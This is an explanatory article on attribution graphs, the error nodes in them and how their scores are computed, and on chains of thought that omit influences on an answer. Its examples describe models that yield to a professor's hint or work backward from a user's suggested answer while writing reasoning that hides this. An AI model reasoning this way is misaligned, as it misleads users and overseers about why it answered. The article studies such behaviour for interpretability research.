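# Attribution-graph error nodes and unverbalized influences on reasoning models' answers

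## The two kinds of explanation and what each can leave out

People use attribution graphs and chains of thought to explain why a language model answered as it did, but both leave something out. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside the model that led it to produce one particular word. It traces the computation through features, which are internal units that often stand for a concept a person can recognize. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into error nodes, which come with no interpretation. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it gives its answer, and it does not mark what it omits. A model may change its answer because of a hint in the question, then write several paragraphs of reasoning that never mention the hint. Such a hint is called an unverbalized influence on the answer.

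What these explanations leave out matters to the extent that people rely on them, and many rely heavily on chains of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing what the model had computed. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

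### From text to a probability for each word

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the stream as a channel that all the model's components share. Each component reads from it and writes back by addition, so that for every layer, leaving aside a rescaling step:

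stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the residual stream is the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added to it. Without this additivity, it would be very hard to split an answer into separate contributions.

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token position at a time. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there. Attention moves information between positions. Each of the many heads in an attention layer assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The head calculates these weights separately from the information it copies. Attribution graphs in their original form have a serious restriction,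 because they cover only the copying and leave out how the weights are calculated.

After the last layer the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(B) = exp(logit of B) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose, for illustration, that only the letters B and C are serious candidates and that C is two logits ahead. C then has e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of B, or about 88 percent against 12. If something in the prompt adds four logits to B, B rises to 88 percent and C falls to 12. But if B had started two logits ahead, the same four logits would have raised it only from 88 percent to 99.8. An influence can therefore look large in logits and small in probability, which makes it hard to compare studies that use different measures.

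The model then selects a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are poor units for explaining an MLP because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers get around this by training a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers that imitates their output using features, which are units that are mostly inactive and are each meant to stand for one concept. (Other work uses "feature" for any pattern of activity that tracks a concept, but attribution graphs use the learned units.) In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial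 model from Anthropic. They labeled features by reading examples of text on which each one was active.

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example shows the method working. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for "Austin", features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku itself. The Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

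*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Each edge measures the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges into a feature sum to that feature's input. To make the effects add up this way, the method uses a modified model built for the one prompt under study. In this model, features replace the MLPs, and attention weights are fixed at their values from the original run. Error nodes add the difference between the true MLP outputs and the features' approximation of them, so the modified model's output matches the original exactly. *Circuit Tracing* describes error nodes as seeming to "pop out of nowhere" because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

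(*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the same term for something else, a graph of how the tokens of a prompt and a response influence one another, with no internal features in it.)

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter.

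### Reasoning models and their chains of thought

A model may write a chain of thought because the user asks it to think step by step, or because its training rewarded it for doing so. A reasoning model is one trained to write such text, often at length, before it answers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a plain-language article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares this kind of text to what a tutor might say to a student.

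A chain of thought resembles a tutor's explanation in style, but a tutor usually has the answer before explaining it, while a model writes its chain of thought before the answer. Once the model has written "13", every later token can draw on it through attention, and the final sum may well depend on it. The chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer as well as describe it.

Nothing in the mechanics makes the text a full record, however. The whole prompt stays available to attention at every step, so a sentence in the question can act on the final answer directly, whatever the model has written in between. And each token takes a full pass through all the layers, most of whose work never reaches the page. Haiku's arithmetic is a small example, which Barez and colleagues retell from the work of Lindsey's group. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features resembling entries in a lookup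 table with others that did approximate addition. When someone asked how it had got the result, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do. (That was an explanation after the fact rather than a chain of thought, but the gap between text and computation is of the same sort.)

An attribution graph covers the computation behind one output token, while a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens and appears to cover all the reasoning behind the answer.

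### The professor's hint

Suppose a model is asked which of these conducts heat best: (A) glass, (B) aluminum, (C) copper or (D) wood. It correctly answers C. When the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B" is added before the question, the model answers B. In its chain of thought, it writes that metals conduct better than glass or wood, that manufacturers use aluminum for heat sinks and saucepans, and that aluminum is therefore the best choice, but it doesn't mention the professor. The question is invented, but the pattern comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, in which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor to questions from standard test sets.

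The evidence for the professor's influence is that the same model answers C without the hint. Nobody could find that influence by reading the argument alone, because its only false statement is its conclusion.

Judging from published graphs of similar prompts, an attribution graph of the token "B" would probably explain less than one might hope. Ameisen and colleagues computed the graph for a question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. It contained a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", a feature that promotes saying "B", and a direct path from the letter in the list of options. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that selection happened in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed without explaining. In the heat question, the graph would probably run from the places where "B" or "aluminum" already appears to a feature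 for saying "B". Those places include the professor's sentence and the last line of the model's own reasoning. The last line is likely the stronger influence, because by then the reasoning has already reached aluminum as the answer.

A graph of an earlier token might be more informative, such as the token where the reasoning turns from metals in general to aluminum. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which uses attribution graphs to check individual reasoning steps, treats the choice of token as critical because it determines which moment of the computation is studied.

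Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace a hint's influence on a model's reasoning. They gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute, by 5, and added that the user had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph for that value, the 4 from the hint and the 5 from the coming multiplication fed into a feature for 4 divided by 5, so the model had worked backward from the suggested answer. Suppressing those features pushed the model away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the outcome of its reasoning. This is about as strong as the evidence gets for a single case. Still, the graph did not show why the model attended to the hint at all. The researchers could only conjecture that features related to flattery or to using hints were involved.

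A later extension, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), fills part of that gap by breaking each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position a head reads for and one at the position it reads from. On the World War II question, they found "correct answer" features on option B that drew the relevant heads' attention to it. They traced those features back to features for 1945 and the end of the war, but at that point error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

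The professor's hint might influence the answer through a feature with a recognizable label, in which case the graph contains what the model's written reasoning lacks. The influence might also lie in attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed, or pass through an error node. An error node would be consistent with the hint having mattered, but equally consistent with many other explanations. An unverbalized influence need not be an error node, and most error nodes are presumably unrelated to hints of this kind.

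### Faithful, complete and plausible

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse in a case like this. An explanation is faithful if what it conveys is true of the computation that produced the answer, complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered, and plausible if it convinces a reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations its standard form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the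 highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation can be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have to test this indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

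Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be complete to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues make completeness one of four conditions for faithfulness. The steps in the text must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound (a condition they apply less strictly). By that definition, the argument about saucepans is unfaithful simply because it doesn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that any short text about a vast distributed computation has to omit most of it, and that leaving something out doesn't make the text false.

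In the professor case, the model may have been going to answer B whatever it wrote, so that the argument about aluminum had no effect on the answer. Or the hint may have tilted the argument toward aluminum, and the argument then produced the answer. The text would then give a real cause of the answer but omit what caused the argument. A reader would see the same words in both cases. Barez and colleagues could fairly reply that the reader is misled either way, since the answer would have been C without the professor and the text doesn't indicate that. They ask only for the critical causes, not a record of every internal step, and the professor surely qualifies as one. But the two cases call for different tests, and calling both "unfaithful" obscures which one occurred. It is better to distinguish "unfaithful" from "incomplete", and to treat an unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness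 until more is known.

Completeness, faithfulness and plausibility are also separate properties of attribution graphs. Error nodes show where a graph is incomplete. A graph with very few of them could still be unfaithful, because a rewritten model can match the original's output through different steps. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", Ameisen and colleagues found that one type of transcoder revealed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over successive layers. They preferred a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to many later layers, and it produced a shorter graph without that reinforcement. If the reinforcement is real, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, and no error node shows this. The published diagrams also depend on people to name the features and group them by hand, and a neat story about Dallas and Texas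 is persuasive for some of the same reasons as a neat paragraph about heat sinks.

Both remainders, then, are failures of completeness, but researchers know different things about them. They can compute an error node exactly by subtracting the imitation's output from the MLP's true output, but they don't know what it represents. In the professor example, they know exactly what the text left out because they put it there, but they don't know the total of all the influences on the answer, so they have nothing to compare it with. The order of the options, the phrasing of the question, or something no one has thought to vary may also have swayed the model.

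It is therefore an open question whether there are comparable ways to measure what the two kinds of explanation leave out. A harder question is whether we can guarantee, for either kind, that what it leaves out accounts for no more than a stated part of the answer.

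## How error nodes arise and how their share of an answer is scored

How much of an MLP's output ends up in error nodes depends on how well the features reconstruct it, which depends on how researchers train them.

### Training features to imitate an MLP

The simplest kind of transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan words in advance, describes it with two equations. In slightly simplified notation they are

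a = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

The list of numbers that enters the MLP is x. Each row of the encoder, W_enc, determines which pattern in x activates one feature. The function f sets most of the results to zero, so a contains only a few active features. The decoder, W_dec, has one column per feature. The imitation of the MLP's output, ŷ, is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The two b terms are constants that training also adjusts. For the Qwen-3 family of open models, the study used transcoders with 163,840 features in every layer.

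With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that stays relevant through ten layers may turn up as ten nearly identical features. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues reduces this duplication by letting each feature write to later layers as well as its own. For layer ℓ:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The imitation of the third MLP combines features from layers 1, 2 and 3, using a separate decoder for each layer.

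Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimize a sum of two terms, while the language model itself stays as it is:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and measures how far the imitation is from the true output y. The second runs over all features in all layers and penalizes activity. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalized little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty works roughly like a count of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i‖ is the overall length of feature i's decoder vectors. Without it, features with tiny activations and huge decoder vectors would incur almost no penalty.

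The two terms conflict. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes a graph easier to read but the imitation worse. Part of every error node therefore results from researchers' choice to make graphs more readable. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Haiku and for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. Their largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7 percent.

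Larger transcoders leave smaller errors, but with diminishing returns. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and measured the share of the variation in MLP outputs that the features failed to reproduce. Doubling the number of features cut this share by about 11 percent, and doubling the number active at once cut it by about 9 percent. If the trend for the total number of features held far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

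Errors also vary by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in each of Qwen's 36 layers, the unreproduced share was between 5 and 12 percent in the first few layers. It rose above 40 percent in the middle layers, 15 to 19, and fell below 4 percent in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features in the middle layers.

### Making the rewritten model match

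The most direct use of a trained transcoder is to replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. To exclude trivial completions, they had selected prompts that 18L completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher.

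The figure is as low as half, even though the features miss only about a tenth of what the MLPs do, because small errors accumulate. Errors in imitating the first MLP alter the residual stream, so the next layer's features receive input that the original model would never have produced. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so it is likely to do worse on the altered ones, and its errors alter the stream further.

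A graph of a model that often gives a different answer would be a poor explanation of the original. Attribution graphs therefore describe the corrected, single-prompt version, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. Besides the attention weights, they hold fixed the denominators that the model uses to rescale the residual stream. They take these values from one run of the original model on the prompt. From the same run, at every layer and every token position, they calculate

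e = y − ŷ

and add e to the features' output as a constant. If an MLP produced (4, −1) at some position and the features produced (3, −1.5), the error is (1, 0.5). Real vectors have thousands of entries, and a prompt of 100 tokens in a 36-layer model has 3,600 of these error vectors.

The correction stops errors from accumulating. At the first layer, the features receive the same stream as the original MLP, and their output plus e equals the MLP's output. The second layer's features therefore also receive the correct stream, and so on up to the logits.

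The resulting match with the original model would be perfect even if the features were useless. If a transcoder's features never became active, ŷ would be zero everywhere, e would equal the whole MLP output, and the graph would consist only of tokens, error nodes and an answer. To judge the features, we need to measure how much they contribute to the answer and how much the corrections do.

The match also holds only for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. If a researcher suppresses a feature in the local model, the error vectors stay at their recorded values, whereas the MLPs in the real model would respond to the change.

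In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced paths through transcoder features and showed that a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges if the transcoders make no errors. They noted that one could add error nodes to account for any difference caused by transcoder errors, an idea they took from work on a related kind of feature. Ameisen and colleagues later made error nodes a standard part of the graph.

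### Why nothing leads into an error node

With attention and rescaling fixed, only the features' own thresholds remain nonlinear. Between one feature and the next, every effect is a matter of multiplying and adding. The weight of an edge from source s to target t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. To find w, the method follows the source's decoder vectors along every route to the target's encoder, either straight up the residual stream or across positions through attention heads, and adds up the results. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making such graphs, explain that a single backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges at once.

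An error vector is part of the residual stream, as are the features' contributions, so the same calculation gives its effect on everything downstream, with e replacing a_s and the decoder vectors. These effects determine the error node's outgoing edges.

An incoming edge requires a rule that gives the node's value as a sum of effects from earlier nodes. A feature has such a rule in its encoder. An error node has none, because it is only the recorded difference between the nonlinear MLP's output and the features' reconstruction of it. In the real model, this difference does depend on the prompt and on earlier layers, but describing how would require an account of the part of the MLP's behavior that the transcoder failed to capture. The method therefore treats the error as a constant and gives the error node no incoming edges.

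Like error nodes, tokens have no incoming edges, but this leaves nothing unexplained because tokens are the model's input. A researcher who traces an answer backward therefore always ends at either a prompt token or an error node. Paths that end at an error node are only partly explained.

### Turning edges into shares

Ameisen and colleagues use this fact to measure how much of an answer their graphs explain. Because some edges are negative, they drop the signs and divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same node. For example, if a feature receives 3 from one source and −2 from another, its input is 1, and the signed shares would be an awkward 300 percent and −200 percent. Without the signs, the shares are 60 and 40 percent. An error pushing against the answer therefore counts as much as an equally strong one pushing toward it. They mention setting negative edges to zero as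 an alternative.

The shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Each row sums to 1, except the rows for tokens and error nodes, which contain only zeros.

A node can also influence the output through other nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on, so total influence is

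B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop back and the sum ends after a finite number of terms. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I, the identity matrix. The series starting with I must therefore be the inverse of I − A, and removing the I at the front gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

It may help to picture a marker that starts at the output token and moves backward through the graph. At each node it moves to one of the node's sources, with a probability equal to that source's share. The influence of a node on the output, as B defines it, is the probability that the marker passes through that node. Since the marker cannot go in circles, it must stop somewhere, and it can stop only at a node that has no inputs. Only tokens and error nodes fit that description, so

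influence of all tokens + influence of all error nodes = 1

Zhuo and colleagues state this identity. Its first term is the replacement score, and its second term, which equals 1 minus the replacement score, is the error share of an answer. Nothing leads into an error node, so no path from a token to the output passes through one. The replacement score therefore counts only paths that run through features and direct connections from tokens to the output.

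An error share measures influence within the graph, so a share of 0.4 does not mean that removing the errors would cut the answer's probability by 40 percent. Some evidence suggests that influence calculated this way tracks real effects. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn in the underlying model and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did. The test covered features, so it is weaker evidence about error nodes.

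### A small worked example

A small example graph has one token, one feature F, two error nodes (E1 and E2) and one output. The output receives an input of 3 from F and 1 from E2. F receives 2 from the token and 2 from E1. After normalization, the output gets 0.75 of its input from F and 0.25 from E2, and F gets 0.5 from the token and 0.5 from E1.

The marker stops at E2 with probability 0.25. It moves to F with probability 0.75, and from there goes to the token or to E1 with equal probability, so it reaches each with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

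| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its own input that is not error |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 (by definition) | 0.75 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Token | 0.375 | no inputs |
| E1 | 0.375 | no inputs |
| E2 | 0.25 | no inputs |

The contributions of the token and the two error nodes add up to 1. The replacement score is 0.375 and the error share is 0.625. Half of F's own input comes from an error node, so that half of the reason F was active is unknown. Someone looking only at the output might still think the answer is well explained, because three quarters of the output's input comes from F, which has a readable label.

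The completeness score gives credit for such partial explanations. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of them that is not error, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. Here that gives

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 1.125 / 1.75 ≈ 0.64

The two scores have a simple relationship. Each time the marker takes a step, it may land on an error node. The error share is the probability that this happens at some point before the marker stops, and 1 minus the completeness score is the average risk per step. It follows that

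1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / (average number of steps)

In the example, the marker always takes one step and takes a second with probability 0.75, so it averages 1.75 steps. Dividing 0.625 by 1.75 gives about 0.36. A graph with long paths can have a high completeness score and still lose most of its influence to errors, because the small risk of reaching an error node recurs at every step.

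The definitions vary a little. Ameisen and colleagues weight several possible output tokens by their probabilities, while Zhuo and colleagues consider only the most likely one. By default, the circuit-tracer library starts from the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if they cover 95 percent of the probability.

The completeness score also depends on whether the average includes tokens and error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues' formula, which they base on Ameisen and colleagues' definition, leaves them out. A program that subtracted the error share from 1 in every row of A would give these nodes a score of 1, because their rows are empty, and completeness in the example would be 0.77 instead of 0.64. Hanna and colleagues mention the replacement score in their paper on the library but don't restate the formula for either score, so it would be wise to check the code before comparing the library's completeness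 scores with published ones.

### Pruning, and why removed nodes count as errors

A full attribution graph is too large to read. With around a hundred active features at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 80 percent of their total influence. They then do the same with the remaining edges, using a threshold of 98 percent. This typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. The Python library *circuit-tracer* uses the same two thresholds by default, according to its PyPI page.

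When pruning removes a node, the scores still have to account for what that node contributed to the remaining nodes. Deleting the contribution and rescaling the rest would make it possible to raise a score by removing nodes that lower it. In the worked example, E2 has the least influence of any node. Without it, the output would appear to get all its input from F, and the replacement score would rise from 0.375 to 0.5 even though no more of the output had been explained.

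Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. Removing a feature then lowers the score by however much influence passed through it. They illustrate the trade-off with a prompt that asks for the acronym of the fictional International Advanced Security Group. The graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27.

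The error share of a pruned graph therefore comes from two sources: real error nodes, which nobody can currently interpret, and features that the transcoder captured but researchers pruned to make the graph readable. Researchers can recover the pruned features by loosening the threshold, so only the score of an unpruned graph measures what the transcoder missed.

Long texts add another kind of error node. Because a graph takes more computing resources when more features are active, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace back only from the most influential nodes and stop at a set number. As they trace, they count nodes they have not yet explored as errors. The PyPI page lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. At a hundred active features per token, a text of 75 tokens would reach that limit, and a reasoning model's chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens.

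Some pruning is still useful. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from five organizations, compared many transcoder designs. It found that the best way to get a small graph was to train a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as were wanted in the end, and then prune. Training for extreme sparsity from the start gave lower replacement scores at the same final size.

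### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues compare transcoders on several prompts, including "Examiner interviews are available via", a phrase from patent paperwork that 18L completes with "telephone". For this prompt, they report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders that have the same total number of features.

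The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the risk of landing on an error node at each step was about the same, 20 and 22 percent. The difference lies in the length of the walk. Dividing each error share by the risk per step gives about 2.0 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the per-layer ones. (These figures also suggest that tokens and error nodes were not part of the average. If they had been, the cross-layer walk would have averaged slightly less than one step, and every walk takes at least one.)

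For the Copenhagen analogy, Ameisen and colleagues also directly measured the length of paths from tokens to the output, which averaged 2.3 in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If the model does perform the reinforcement that is missing from the cross-layer graph, part of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from skipping steps that the model takes. The replacement score cannot distinguish skipped steps from a better explanation.

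The telephone figures describe a single prompt. Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other choice of method. Adding features also helped considerably, but the gains shrank as the transcoders grew.

Other groups have since published scores for open models. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper describing a library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For one GPT-2 prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', they report a replacement score of 0.77. Zhuo and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to compare four ways of limiting the number of active features in a cross-layer transcoder. Their own method sets one limit for the whole model and lets features from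 different layers compete for it. The method they call Per-Layer TopK fixes the number of active features in each layer, but it still uses a cross-layer transcoder, unlike the per-layer transcoders that scored 0.37.

| Work | Model and prompts | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Implied steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18L, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
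| Ameisen and colleagues | 18L, same prompt | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, rounded | Cross-layer | 0.8 | 0.95 | about 4 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 | 3.9 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | same | JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 | 4.0 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | same | Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.578 | 0.889 | 3.8 |
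| Zhuo and colleagues | same | Per-Layer TopK | 0.577 | 0.894 | 4.0 |

(The last column comes from the formula above. For averages over many prompts it is only approximate.)

Zhuo and colleagues' results also show that the size of the errors predicts their influence poorly. Of the four transcoders, JumpReLU had by far the worst reconstruction, failing to reproduce 32 percent of the variation against 27 percent for Cross-Layer TopK, yet it had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360, which gave influence more routes through the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders made their errors smaller without raising the replacement score.

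An error vector affects the replacement score only to the extent that later features or the output respond to it, so a small error may matter more than a large one in a direction that has no effect downstream. Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders directly for a high replacement score, but training became unstable and the results were noisy. Researchers therefore continue to minimize reconstruction error and hope that this also raises the replacement score.

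### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The telephone graph for 18L and the average Qwen graph have almost the same replacement score, 0.61 and 0.617, but their completeness scores are 0.80 and 0.90. By the formula above, the Qwen graphs lose the same share of influence to errors but spread the loss over about twice as many steps. This may be partly because Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers and 18L has 18. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that CLT-Forge's transcoders are the best, or that graphs have become more complete since 2025.

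Another obstacle is that Ameisen and colleagues publish the telephone graphs in pruned form, and it is not entirely clear whether the scores beside them describe the graphs before or after pruning. Some models also need special treatment. In GPT-2, for example, the first token of any text has unusually large activations, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the attribution. Finally, a transcoder with more active features per token tends to score higher but produces graphs that are harder to read.

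A fair comparison changes only the transcoder and keeps the model, prompts, output tokens and pruning the same. Zhuo and colleagues' four rows do this, but the researchers give no margins of error, so the 0.01 gap between second and third place might not hold on another 100 prompts.

The choice of prompts matters most for cases where a hint changes the answer. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the correct next token with a probability below about 82 percent, and the token was rare in ordinary text and had not already appeared in the prompt. These rules exclude trivial predictions. They would also exclude the heat conduction question, where the professor's hint led the model to answer B, because B is wrong and appears twice in the prompt.

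## What error nodes contain and what their scores do not count

A graph's error share measures how much of the influence on an answer begins in error nodes, not what those nodes contain. Some may hold concepts that the transcoder never learned, such as a disease that was rare in its training text. Others may be artifacts of the transcoder's imperfect imitation of the model and correspond to no concept in the model. Adding features to the transcoder should help with missing concepts but may do little about artifacts.

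### Missing concepts and artifacts

Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations from a few active features, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input.

The autoencoder's error is x − SAE(x), where x is the original list and SAE(x) is the rebuilt list. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of this error with a linear function of x. They suggested that this half contained features the autoencoder had not yet learned, and that the autoencoder itself had introduced the rest.

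Suppose that x is a sum of concepts, each with its own direction, and that the autoencoder has no feature for one of them. The component of x along that direction then ends up in the error, and that component is a linear function of x. Now suppose that the autoencoder has the feature but activates it only above a threshold of 0.5. At a strength of 0.7, the concept is rebuilt correctly and the error is zero. At 0.4, the feature stays off and the error is 0.4. The error is also zero when the concept is absent, so no straight line fits all three points.

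An autoencoder's error can be linear in its input x even when no concept is missing. If the autoencoder made every feature 10 percent too weak, for example, the error would be 0.1x. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports almost no shrinkage of this kind in the autoencoders it studied.

Their main experiment tested the idea of missing concepts more directly. They trained autoencoders only on medical text, about 195,000 question-and-answer examples, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set trained on many kinds of text. Both rebuilt activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 models. The medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variation, and a linear function could predict less of the remaining error. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, whereas the Gemma Scope features that responded to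 medical text included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". At least some of the error therefore seems to depend on which concepts an autoencoder's limited number of features represent.

O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report that the nonlinear part rose, measured as a share of all the variation in x. If so, the nonlinear error grew in absolute terms even as the total error shrank, and training on a narrow domain may have reduced the number of missing concepts while adding artifacts.

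They also cite two findings from other groups in which the missing concepts were ordinary ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. Autoencoders trained on text typical of pretraining lacked features for refusing a request, while ones trained on chats had them. A transcoder whose training data contained few suggested answers might likewise have no feature for deferring to a professor, though this is speculation.

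Like autoencoders, transcoders have a limited number of features, and Ameisen and colleagues name this as one cause of the error nodes in their graphs. The linear test does not carry over as easily, because it relies on the autoencoder's input and target being the same list. An MLP is nonlinear, so a concept that it computes and the transcoder lacks may well be a nonlinear function of the MLP's input. A fairer test would try to predict the error from the MLP's output. Both studies examined autoencoders, and there is no good reason to assume that error nodes in attribution graphs also split half and half.

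### Removing the errors

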